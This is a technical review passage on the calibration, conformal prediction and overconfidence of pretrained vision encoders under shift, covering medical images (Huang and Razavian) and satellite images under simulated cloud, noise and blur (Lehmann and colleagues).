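A model can be more accurate under shift without being better calibrated, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, not on the size of its lead. Suppose a network trained from scratch labels 80% of shifted pixels correctly with an average confidence of 85%, and a pretrained one labels 90% correctly with an average confidence of 97%. The pretrained network makes half as many mistakes but is overconfident by 7 points instead of 5. Test-time augmentation in fog had a similar outcome, as did the BRAVO comparison of DINOv2 with DeiT III, which found a large gain in mIoU but none in ECE.

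Error ranking can also get worse as accuracy improves. For example, a doctor might check the 25 scans out of 100 on which a network is least confident. If the network makes 20 mistakes and 15 are among those 25 scans, 5 go unnoticed. A more accurate network might make only 10 mistakes, but if only 3 are among its 25 least confident scans, 7 go unnoticed. It is not known whether DINOv2 resembles the second network on small polyps. Kutlusan and Li computed several of their accuracy measures later from saved models, so someone with those models could find out without new training by fitting a temperature on the validation images and measuring ECE and error ranking on the external sets.

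## Medical image classification with general and specialist pretraining

Kutlusan and Li trained medical networks from scratch but did not measure their confidence. Huang and Razavian (2026) measured it in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, but only for pretrained networks. They asked whether a medical image classifier is better calibrated when its encoder is pretrained on images of the same kind, such as retinal photographs, or on general images. They also tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of one label with a confidence.

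### Linear probes on nine datasets

The team trained a linear probe on each encoder instead of fully fine-tuning it, partly because full fine-tuning can inflate confidence and partly because some medical models are available only as precomputed features. They used three encoders on every dataset: a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k labels, DINOv2, and BioMedCLIP. They apparently count BioMedCLIP as general, although it was trained on biomedical images and captions.

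Each type of image also had two specialist encoders. For retinal photographs, these were two versions of RETFound, one pretrained by masked reconstruction (MAE) and the other by DINOv2's self-distillation. For tissue slides, they were UNI, which uses self-distillation, and CTransPath, which uses contrastive learning (training to distinguish altered copies of one image from other images). For chest X-rays, they were Rad-DINO, which applies DINOv2's method to X-rays, and MRM, which fills in hidden parts of X-rays and their accompanying reports.

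The table gives the ECE of each probe before any correction. The self-distilled specialists are RETFound-DINOv2, UNI and Rad-DINO, and the others are RETFound-MAE, CTransPath and MRM.

| Dataset | ImageNet-21k | DINOv2 | BioMedCLIP | Specialist, self-distilled | Other specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (eye diseases) | 7.5% | 15.4% | 8.4% | 8.6% | 4.4% |
| IDRiD (diabetic eye disease) | 11.5% | 9.4% | 10.2% | 8.8% | 4.8% |
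| APTOS2019 (diabetic eye disease) | 12.4% | 8.3% | 4.1% | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| CRC100K (bowel tissue) | 19.9% | 6.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| TCGA (cancer types) | 5.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| BraTS-Path (brain tumour tissue) | 13.8% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
| RSNA (pneumonia) | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| POLCOVID (COVID-19, pneumonia) | 22.4% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| COVID-Rad (lung diseases) | 7.9% | 7.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 6.7% |

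Huang and Razavian conclude that specialist self-supervised pretraining usually gives better calibration than general pretraining, that supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k gives worse calibration, and that recalibration does not remove these differences.

A specialist has the lowest ECE on seven of the nine datasets, and BioMedCLIP has the lowest on the other two. This count favours the specialists because it uses the better of two specialists on each dataset. Comparing DINOv2 with the self-distilled specialists is fairer, since the pretraining objective is roughly the same and mainly the images differ. In this comparison, the specialist has lower ECE on eight of the nine datasets, sometimes by a small margin.

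TCGA is the exception. UNI was the most accurate model on that dataset, at 81.6% against 70.0% for DINOv2, but had the worst ECE. Huang and Razavian suggest a mismatch between UNI's pretraining data and the test data, which is hard to reconcile with its high accuracy. *THUNDER* (2025), a benchmark of tissue-slide models, also found that some models, including a later version of UNI, classified well but were not well calibrated.

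### Low calibration error from uninformative probabilities

RETFound-MAE has the lowest ECE on Retina and IDRiD, but also the worst Brier score on both. Half of the Retina training images are normal, and a sixth show each of three conditions. A model that returned these frequencies for every image would have a Brier score of

$$1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2-3\left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2\approx 0.67,$$

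if the test images had the same mix. RETFound-MAE's score is also 0.67. On IDRiD the same calculation gives 0.74, and RETFound-MAE scored 0.73. Its probabilities were therefore barely more useful than the class frequencies, which explains how its ECE could be so low. He and colleagues had already found that masked-reconstruction encoders do poorly with linear probes, and this may be the reason here too.

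Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, reports a similar case in a benchmark of eight encoders on tissue images. On three datasets, with 1% of the training labels, CLIP separated the classes worst of the eight but had the lowest ECE after temperature scaling. On one of these datasets, where 1% of the labels meant only 33 training images, CLIP's probe gave 92% of the test images the same label.

Another reason Retina and IDRiD are weak evidence is that their test sets are probably small, since these retinal datasets have only 336 and 329 training images. If a test set had 150 images spread over eight confidence bins, a perfectly calibrated model with 60% accuracy would typically have an ECE of about 9% by chance. Most of the differences in the first two rows of the table are no larger than that.

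### Supervised pretraining and the settings of the probe

The ImageNet-21k encoder has the highest ECE on six datasets and is nearly tied with DINOv2 for the highest on RSNA. But it is the only supervised encoder in the study and was trained on different images from the others, so the results can't show that training on labels caused its poor calibration.

The BraTS-Path results suggest that the probe was the cause. The ImageNet-21k probe was 87.3% accurate, about the same as DINOv2's 86.9%, but its ECE was 13.8%. Overconfidence can't make ECE much larger at this accuracy, so the probe must have been nearly certain of almost every answer. Temperature scaling lowered its ECE to 4.0% and its Brier score from 0.28 to 0.19, the same as DINOv2's. The features evidently supported equally good predictions, and most of the difference came from the scale of the scores. That scale depends on how strongly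 the probe is regularised and how large the encoder's features are, as well as on what the encoder learned.

Koyun tested whether regularisation strength affects how the encoders rank by fitting probes at five strengths on three datasets. The ranking by how well the encoders separated the classes changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the ranking at the standard setting. The ranking by uncorrected ECE was almost unrelated to the one at the standard setting, with a correlation of 0.02. Huang and Razavian report no such check, so another reasonable probe might have reordered much of their ECE table.

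### What recalibration changes

The claim that recalibration does not close the gap rests partly on retinal results that look wrong. After temperature scaling, DINOv2's listed Brier score on APTOS2019 rises from 0.36 to 0.67, and its AUROC for diagnosis falls from 90.4 to 60.1. On IDRiD, its listed accuracy falls from 81.2% to 73.4%. Temperature scaling never changes accuracy, so the results before and after scaling must come from different probes or contain an error.

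As expected, accuracy stays almost constant on the tissue and X-ray datasets. The table below gives the published ECE values averaged over those six datasets.

| Encoder | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k labels | 12.1% | 6.0% |
| DINOv2 | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| BioMedCLIP | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| UNI (tissue) or Rad-DINO (X-rays) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Temperature scaling removed more than half of the largest gap, between ImageNet-21k and the specialists, but 4 points remained. The gap between DINOv2 and the specialists was only about 1 point and did not shrink. Huang and Razavian are therefore right that differences remain after recalibration. Label smoothing often made well-calibrated probes worse, for instance raising Rad-DINO's ECE on COVID-Rad from 1.5% to 5.3%.

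Accuracy could explain some of the remaining difference. UNI was 7 points more accurate than DINOv2 on BraTS-Path and nearly 12 points more accurate on TCGA. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that the value of specialist pretraining depends on the type of image. DINOv3, the general-purpose successor to DINOv2, was competitive with BioMedCLIP on chest X-rays but far less accurate than UNI on tissue slides.

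The encoders may also differ in size. Huang and Razavian describe them all as large vision transformers, but according to *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025), Rad-DINO uses the smaller ViT-Base. Huang and Razavian also say they test seven models but list eight, and they give TCGA 32 classes but name 30. Their X-ray captions mention MRI scans and RadImageNet, a model that is not in the study. These inconsistencies don't change the ECE values, but they and the retinal rows are reasons not to rely on small differences.

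### The missing comparison with random weights

Unlike Huang and Razavian, Sambyal and colleagues included networks trained only on the medical task. However, they used older architectures and compared these networks only with ones pretrained on ImageNet. Besides the retinal photographs, they used tissue patches and a set of 317 chest X-rays. On the X-rays, pretraining made the networks more accurate, but calibration showed no clear trend. Roschewitz and colleagues likewise found hardly any calibration gain on chest X-rays from another hospital.

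Sambyal and colleagues also fine-tuned ImageNet networks with an extra task, which was to recognise whether each image had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rotation}}.$$

On the retinal and tissue images, these networks were better calibrated than ones fine-tuned without the rotation task, and their accuracy was similar or higher. The team suggests that the rotation task acts as a regulariser. Self-supervision can therefore help during adaptation as well as in pretraining, though not when adaptation only trains a linear probe on a frozen encoder.

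### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a hospital wants sets of labels that contain the right diagnosis 80% of the time, and it has nine labelled X-rays that the model was not trained on. Real calibration sets are much larger, but the steps are the same:

1. Score each calibration image by one minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. Sorted, the nine scores might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85.
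2. With $n$ images and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, take the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. Here that is rank $10\times 0.8=8$, so the threshold is 0.60.
3. For a new X-ray, keep every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.60, which means a probability of at least 0.40.

If the model gives a new X-ray probabilities of 0.50 for healthy, 0.42 for pneumonia and 0.08 for COVID-19, the set contains healthy and pneumonia. If it gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.93, the set contains only that diagnosis. The set can even be empty when the probabilities are close together, such as 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27.

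The guarantee does not require calibrated probabilities. If the new X-ray comes from the same source as the nine others, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, so it is among the lowest eight at least 80% of the time. But this is an average over all patients, so the sets could contain the right answer for 90% of healthy patients and only 50% of those with a rare disease. A poor model also satisfies the guarantee by returning large sets, so researchers compare models by average set size.

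### Better calibration without smaller sets

Huang and Razavian found that temperature scaling and label smoothing did not make the prediction sets smaller, even where they lowered ECE. UNI and Rad-DINO gave much smaller sets than the other encoders, while RETFound's sets were in most cases only slightly smaller than those of the general encoders. They note that more accurate models tended to have smaller sets.

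For a task with two classes, such as RSNA, temperature scaling cannot change these sets. It applies the same increasing function to every score, so the threshold moves with the scores and the same labels pass. With more classes, it can reorder some scores, but the effect is usually small.

Other kinds of conformal prediction respond more strongly. The method in the X-ray example is called LAC. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead score a label $y$ by adding up the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it:

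$$s(x,y)=\sum_{k:\,p_k>p_y}p_k+u\,p_y,$$

where $u$ is a random number that makes the coverage exact. APS gives hard images longer lists, which spreads coverage more evenly over the classes. A variant called RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the list, to keep the sets short.

*On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (Dabah and Tirer, 2024) found that calibrating a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 enlarged its average APS set from 5.3 labels to 9.1, while the average LAC set stayed at about 1.6. Correcting overconfidence moves probability from the top label to the many unlikely ones, so APS has to include more labels to reach its threshold. The larger sets did improve coverage for the classes with the lowest coverage, though. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) proves that more confident predictions give smaller sets on average, and proposes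 fitting the temperature for set size instead of calibration.

### Conformal sets from DINOv2 and CLIP

Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested whether this also holds for foundation models. They trained linear probes for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet on 11 frozen encoders, including four sizes of DINOv2, two CLIP-type models and three self-supervised VICReg convolutional networks.

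More accurate encoders gave smaller prediction sets with all three methods. Each cell in the table gives the value on ImageNet before and after applying a temperature of 1.1, for sets meant to contain the true label 90% of the time.

| Encoder | ECE | LAC set size | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 2.9%, 1.8% | 1.36, 1.36 | 7.50, 10.46 | 1.67, 1.77 |
| DINOv2, giant | 3.7%, 2.1% | 1.18, 1.18 | 4.08, 5.69 | 1.44, 1.50 |
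| CLIP | 2.7%, 1.6% | 3.03, 3.01 | 9.50, 11.11 | 3.73, 3.53 |
| VICReg, ResNet-50x2 | 2.3%, 2.2% | 3.08, 3.09 | 13.49, 16.06 | 3.89, 3.80 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration for every encoder but enlarged the APS sets by 17% to 39%. Coverage of the worst-covered class rose slightly, from 47.6% to 48.2% for the base DINOv2 model. Fillioux and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose the temperature by trying 14 values, so the ECE gains may be slightly overstated.

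They also tested a vision transformer trained only on labelled ImageNet images. Since ImageNet was also the target task, this is effectively a comparison with task-specific training. The supervised model was 76.1% accurate, compared with 75.8% for MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model. The two models' LAC sets averaged 2.36 and 2.39 labels, but the supervised model's APS sets averaged 38.8 labels, compared with 9.4 for MetaCLIP.

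Fillioux and colleagues conclude that foundation models are better suited to conformal prediction. The LAC result does not support this, and the APS result may be due to the training recipe. If the supervised model was trained on smoothed labels, it would assign a little probability to each of the other 999 classes, and APS counts all of it.

### Coverage under distribution shift

The conformal guarantee fails if new images differ from the calibration images. Fillioux and colleagues calibrated on ordinary ImageNet and tested on shifted versions of it. For the base DINOv2 encoder, each cell gives the share of prediction sets that contained the true label, followed by the average set size.

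| Test set | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 90.0%, 1.4 | 90.0%, 7.5 | 90.0%, 1.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 87.9%, 1.4 | 89.2%, 9.5 | 88.1%, 1.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 86.7%, 1.3 | 91.0%, 7.5 | 87.9%, 1.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 64.6%, 1.6 | 89.7%, 25.3 | 73.4%, 3.6 |

On the hardest dataset, LAC's prediction sets missed the true label more than a third of the time, yet they were short enough to look reassuring. APS kept its average coverage, but its sets were so long that few users could act on them, and for at least one class they never included the true label. The team had also trained each probe on the shifted version of the data before the test. A deployed model would not have had that training and might do worse. The test did not include the supervised ImageNet model, so the results don't establish whether foundation models keep their coverage better under shift.

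Huang and Razavian report no results on any of the nine medical datasets for a probe trained at one hospital and tested on images from another. POLCOVID would have allowed such a test because it pools X-rays from 15 Polish hospitals. Huang and Razavian's conformal sets reached the target coverage in every case, as expected when calibration and test images come from the same source.

Koyun tested transfer between hospitals using tissue slides from five hospitals with a single definition of "tumour", training on each hospital in turn and testing on the others. More training labels from the source hospital mostly improved calibration at the others. But more labels worsened calibration when Koyun trained probes to classify bowel polyps and tested them on tumours in lymph nodes. As the share of source labels used rose from 1% to 100%, the expected calibration error (ECE) of UNI and three other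 large encoders increased from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

The second test changed both the tissue and the meaning of the positive class, so it is not a clean distribution shift. Across both kinds of test, adding source labels usually made calibration worse when the probe's AUROC on the target images was below about 0.85, and rarely did when it was higher. Where transfer failed, a temperature fitted on source images also made calibration worse. A hospital would therefore need some labelled images of its own to check whether the probe transfers before using its probabilities or the fitted temperature.

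## Satellite image models under cloud, noise and blur

On medical images from the same source as the training data, specialist encoders were usually better calibrated than DINOv2. Lehmann and colleagues found that, on clean satellite images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images were only about as well calibrated as those pretrained on everyday photographs, and that cloud, noise and blur made the satellite encoders much more overconfident.

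Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to these models. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported a result for the same model, benchmark and type of evaluation. The results differed by at least 5 points in 47 of these cases, and by at least 10 in 18. Lehmann and colleagues searched the same papers for calibration measures such as ECE or the Brier score and found none.

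### Sixteen frozen encoders and three simulated corruptions

Eight of the encoders were trained on satellite or aerial images. Six of these, including Clay, Prithvi and TerraMind, were trained mainly to fill in hidden content. The other two, Panopticon and a satellite version of DINOv3, were trained by self-distillation. Seven general encoders were trained on everyday photographs. Six are ordinary supervised networks, such as ResNet-50 and ViT-L, and the seventh is a ConvNeXt from the DINOv3 family. The last encoder, RCF, applies random convolution filters and is untrained.

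The team froze every encoder. For classification, they trained a linear probe on each of four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. For segmentation, they trained a small convolutional decoder on each of five datasets spanning clouds, land cover, field boundaries and buildings. They tested RCF only on classification.

They then corrupted the test images at five severities. Simulated cloud and shadow covered about 20% of the pixels at the lowest severity and the whole image at the highest. Motion blur averaged each pixel with its horizontal neighbours, over a width of 3 to 21 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Sensor noise replaced each pixel value $x$ with

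$$\tilde{x}=\frac{\text{Poisson}(\eta x)}{\eta}+\sigma\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The first term imitates the random arrival of light at the sensor, which matters more when $\eta$ is small, and the second imitates errors in reading the sensor out. Segmentation used only noise and blur, because one of its datasets has clouds as a class to be found, so added clouds would have made its labels wrong.

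### Equal on clean images, far apart under corruption

On clean images, the satellite encoders averaged 0.847 accuracy and the general ones 0.839. RCF reached 0.739. The table gives the average ECE over the four classification datasets, before any correction.

| Test images | Satellite encoders | General encoders | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Cloud, severity 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
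| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Noise, severity 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Noise, severity 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Blur, severity 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Blur, severity 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The satellite encoders had a higher average ECE than the general encoders in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Most of the gap must come from the satellite encoders' higher confidence, because their accuracy, averaged over all the corruptions, was only slightly lower.

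Two of the datasets include infrared and other bands besides visible colour. On these, the team gave each encoder whichever bands made it more accurate, which could have affected the comparison. On the other two, every encoder received the same colour images, and the gap was slightly larger. At cloud severity 3, ECE was 0.44 for satellite encoders and 0.25 for general ones, although their ECEs on clean images were almost identical (0.023 and 0.024). However, colour images may favour encoders trained on photographs, and the general encoders were also more accurate on the clean colour images (0.917 against 0.884).

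The models' confidence barely fell as the images became unrecognisable. Because nearly all the models were overconfident, the table estimates their average confidence as mean accuracy plus mean ECE across all 16 encoders.

| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Approximate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
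| Noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Random guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.07 on these datasets, so the models recognised almost nothing at the highest noise level. At that level, ECE mostly measures how confident a model is about images it cannot classify. Milder corruptions test calibration better, and the satellite encoders did worse on those too.

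### Clean rankings say little about shifted calibration

A user choosing an encoder would like the best-calibrated one on clean images to remain the best under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Between the clean ECE ranking and the ranking at cloud severity 3, tau was only 0.07. Of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 encoders, about 64 kept their order and 56 reversed it. Clean accuracy predicted shifted ECE somewhat better, with a tau of 0.27. The ECE rankings at cloud severities 3 and 5 agreed well (0.72), so the encoders differ consistently under heavy cloud, but results on clean images predict those differences poorly.

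This is probably partly because the encoders hardly differed on clean images, where their ECEs ranged from 0.020 to 0.064. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images, and even a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy would have an average ECE of roughly 0.02 by chance, so the clean ranking is partly noise.

Underconfidence also seems to have reversed some of the encoders' calibration rankings. Swin-Tiny had the highest clean ECE of all 16 encoders and the lowest at cloud severity 3 (0.09). Fitting a temperature on clean images raised its ECE at that severity to about 0.16, which suggests that its probe was underconfident on clean images, like the newer ImageNet classifiers in *Beyond Overconfidence*.

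A much larger study by Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, supports the general finding. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 ImageNet-pretrained networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted datasets. Of the measures they compared, calibration carried over worst from ordinary to shifted data. Calibration on artificially corrupted images predicted calibration under real shift better than calibration on ordinary data did, and calibration on other real shifted datasets predicted it better still.

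Rankings also changed when Lehmann and colleagues retrained the probes on different amounts of labelled data, from 1% to 75% of the training images. The accuracy rankings at the two extremes agreed fairly well (a tau of 0.75), but the ECE rankings did not (0.28). Calibration was worst with the least data, which is when users are most likely to want a foundation model.

### Pixel-level results

The segmentation experiments gave a similar but weaker result. To compare the groups, the team divided each encoder's pixel-level ECE at the highest severity by its ECE on clean images.

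| Corruption | Increase in ECE, satellite | Increase in ECE, general |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 4.75 times | 3.47 times |
| Noise | 8.30 times | 7.34 times |

Segmentation accuracy fell by similar amounts in both groups. Under blur, the difference between the groups in ECE increase is large compared with the variation among encoders, but under noise it is not. ResNet-50, a general encoder, had the second-largest increase under noise, at 10 times, behind Clay at 11. Ratios also exaggerate how much calibration worsened for encoders that started with a very low ECE.

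Under noise, the ECE ranking's agreement with the clean ranking fell from a tau of about 0.57 at severity 1 to 0.05 at severity 3. The accuracy ranking broke down almost as badly, and accuracy rankings in classification also broke down under noise. Accuracy rankings were therefore more stable than ECE rankings mainly under cloud and blur. With only 1% of the training data, the segmentation ECE ranking was partly the reverse of the ranking with 75% (a tau of −0.33), while the accuracy rankings still agreed slightly (0.22).

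The team left a sixth dataset, of buildings only a few pixels wide, out of the analysis because all the encoders scored almost the same on it. That is a sensible reason, but the encoder rankings on this dataset were also unusually stable, so leaving it out makes the rankings look somewhat less stable overall.

### Specialist images or the pretraining objective

The satellite encoders differ from the general ones in more than their images. Six of the eight learned by reconstruction, and none of the general encoders did. Splitting the satellite group by objective gives these average ECEs at severity 3:

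| Encoders | Cloud | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, reconstruction (6) | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Satellite, self-distillation (2) | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| General (7) | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Under cloud, the self-distilled satellite encoders were close to the general group, so reconstruction pretraining could account for much of the gap between satellite and general encoders there. Under noise and blur, the self-distilled satellite encoders were still clearly worse. Two encoders are too few to settle the question, and they differ greatly, with Panopticon at an ECE of 0.23 and the satellite DINOv3 at 0.33 under cloud severity 3.

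Accuracy results also suggest that the pretraining objective affects robustness. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested satellite models on aerial scenes with 12 kinds of corruption. Models pretrained by masked reconstruction lost between 12 and 29 points of accuracy on average, while models pretrained on satellite images with captions lost between 5 and 8. Both groups had learned from satellite or aerial images, so specialist data alone cannot explain the difference. The paper suggests that reconstructing pixels makes a model sensitive to fine detail, which corruption destroys first. In segmentation, the difference in lost accuracy was smaller, and the reconstruction models were generally more accurate even on corrupted images.

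The satellite DINOv3 can be compared more closely with two of the general encoders: the supervised ViT-L, which has the same architecture, and the DINOv3 ConvNeXt, which was trained with the same method. Both had lower ECE than the satellite model at severity 3 under all three corruptions (under cloud, for example, the supervised ViT-L had 0.21 and the satellite model 0.33). Neither architecture nor training method alone therefore seems to explain the satellite model's higher ECE. But no two encoders differ only in their pretraining images, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of specialist data. Augmentation could also be a cause, because pipelines for everyday photographs often blur images and change their colours during pretraining, while satellite reconstruction models are mostly trained with crops and flips.

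### The rigid-features hypothesis

Lehmann and colleagues propose that satellite pretraining produces rigid features, which change little when the image degrades. The probe then receives nearly the same kind of input as before and stays confident, even though the features no longer contain enough information to identify the scene.

They measured rigidity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks. The method first works out how similar each pair of images is according to the clean features, then does the same for the corrupted features, and compares the two sets of similarities. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the clean and corrupted features, with one row per image and each column shifted to have a mean of zero, then

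$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}.$$

A CKA of 1 means that corruption left the arrangement of the images unchanged, apart from rotation and overall scale. Suppose a model has a single feature, with values of 1, 2 and 3 for three clean images. If cloud changes the values to 2, 1 and 3, CKA is 0.25. If cloud changes them to 11, 12 and 13, CKA is 1, because the images have kept their positions relative to one another.

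With more features than images, the basic formula can find similarity between unrelated data, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) demonstrates with random numbers. Lehmann and colleagues used a corrected version. They report four findings that fit their hypothesis:

- **Similarity.** Average CKA between clean and corrupted features was 0.82 for satellite encoders and 0.61 for general ones.
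- **Confidence.** In general encoders, images whose features moved further tended to receive lower confidence (a correlation of −0.17). In satellite encoders, this link was weaker (−0.07).
- **Confident errors.** The team counted wrong predictions made with confidence above 0.9 on images whose features had moved more than the median. These were 14% of predictions for satellite encoders and 6% for general ones.
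- **Calibration.** Encoders with higher CKA tended to have a larger rise in ECE. The correlation was positive in all 15 conditions, with a median of 0.39, but statistically significant in only six.

The team calls this a hypothesis because all four findings are correlations from a single run, and nobody varied an encoder's rigidity to see whether its calibration changed too. The 15 conditions also reuse the same 15 encoders, so they are not independent tests. Satellite encoders have both higher CKA and higher ECE than the other encoders, and any other difference between the two groups could produce the same correlation. Panopticon is an exception, with a high CKA of 0.79 but the smallest share of confident errors, at 3%.

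High CKA also doesn't show that the features stayed in place, because a shift common to all images leaves CKA unchanged. Such a shift can still change a linear probe's predictions. In the example with values of 11, 12 and 13, a probe that separates two classes at 2.5 would put all three images in the same class, and with more confidence than before. Cloud might similarly move the satellite features a long way in the same direction by brightening every image, which would also give high CKA and confident errors. The team also recorded the cosine similarity between each image's clean and corrupted features, which could help to separate the two explanations, but their argument relies on CKA.

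### Three attempted repairs

Temperature scaling did not help under cloud. The team fitted each temperature on 400 clean images, and at severity 3 the average ECE rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general ones. This shows that the gap between the groups did not come from badly scaled scores on clean data. But temperature scaling does not remove every effect of the probe, since Koyun found that the choice of regularisation can also reorder encoders by ECE.

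Ensembles of five probes lowered ECE at the same severity by about 0.04 on average for satellite encoders and by less than 0.01 for general ones. This is a much weaker result than Ovadia and colleagues obtained with ensembles of whole networks, probably because the five probes make similar predictions. They all use the same frozen features, and the usual training loss for a linear probe has no separate local minima for them to reach. The larger gains for satellite encoders may not come from averaging, because the team trained the ensemble members with a different optimiser from the single probe.

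The third repair replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many functions that fit the training data instead of relying on one. The new classifier roughly halved ECE under severe cloud and kept accuracy about the same, but it tripled ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. It was also harder to train, and the first version gave unstable results for several encoders.

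The Gaussian process may have helped mainly by lowering confidence everywhere, as textures did in the calibration experiments of Roschewitz and colleagues. One could test this by raising the linear probe's temperature until its clean ECE also reached 0.108, then comparing the two under cloud. If they performed equally well, the Gaussian process would offer no benefit beyond what adjusting the temperature provides.

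### Handing over uncertain images

Low confidence became less useful for choosing which images to pass to a person as the corruption grew. Lehmann and colleagues discarded each model's least confident 10% of predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The improvement shrank to almost nothing under heavy corruption, and for a few encoders, discarding those predictions slightly lowered accuracy.

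That measure makes abstention look worse than it is, because discarding 10% of predictions cannot help much when most are wrong. At an accuracy of 0.34, even if every discarded prediction were wrong, accuracy would rise only to 0.38. The team's other measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, is more informative. It is zero for a perfect ordering of predictions and about $-a\ln a$ for a random one, where $a$ is the accuracy.

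| Test images | Excess area, measured | Excess area, random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The random values are estimates from the average accuracy. Compared with them, confidence still seems to have ranked predictions better than chance at severity 3, though much less well than on clean images. A handover scheme would have to pass on well over half the images at that severity. A fixed confidence threshold chosen on clean data would pass on too few, because confidence had barely fallen.

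Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs in the features instead. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) develops such a detector for satellite images. One of its tests used training images from the western half of a dataset's area and test images from the eastern half.

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) uses a small decision tree to accept or reject each prediction based on three warning signs: how unusual the terrain and land cover are compared with the pretraining locations, how far the image's features lie from 64 clusters of pretraining features, and how uncertain an ensemble is. On maps of burn scars, floods and landslides, this combination left fewer failures among the accepted predictions than the entropy of the model's probabilities did. The method decides whether to trust a map but does not produce a calibrated probability, and the tree needs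 labelled examples of success and failure.

### Real shifts and the missing baseline

Tests with simulated corruption don't show whether satellite models are as overconfident under real changes, but Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) found that at least one is, in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*. They tested a larger version of Prithvi, already adapted to American crops, at 37 sites in 12 countries. The model identifies crops from three images taken at different times of year. At eight sites, they changed only the dates of the images, so that they no longer matched the local growing season. Accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high, and ECE rose at seven of the eight sites. The model confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene.

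Dropout sampling, which Lehmann and colleagues did not try, detected the change at all eight sites. Varying the network itself may therefore give more useful uncertainty estimates here than an ensemble of probes. Kolluru and colleagues did not test a general encoder, so their results confirm the overconfidence but do not show that satellite pretraining caused it.

Lehmann and colleagues kept every encoder frozen, so fine-tuning might also give different results. Fine-tuning could adapt the features to the task, but Oh and colleagues found that it worsened CLIP's calibration under distribution shift, so it would not necessarily make satellite encoders less overconfident.

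The random features, the study's only baseline without pretraining, were the worst calibrated of all 16 encoders under cloud and noise at every severity. Their ECE of 0.92 at noise severity 3 means they were almost always wrong and almost certain. Noise probably pushed the untrained filters' outputs far outside the range the probe had learned from. Under blur, the random features matched the satellite models' average ECE of 0.17 at severity 3 and were better calibrated than that average at severity 4 (0.21 against 0.26).

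These results suggest that pretraining of either kind protects calibration against cloud and noise, compared with using no learned features. They do not show that pretraining is better than task-specific training, because RCF does not learn its filters from the labelled images. RCF was also 10 points less accurate than the pretrained encoders on clean images.

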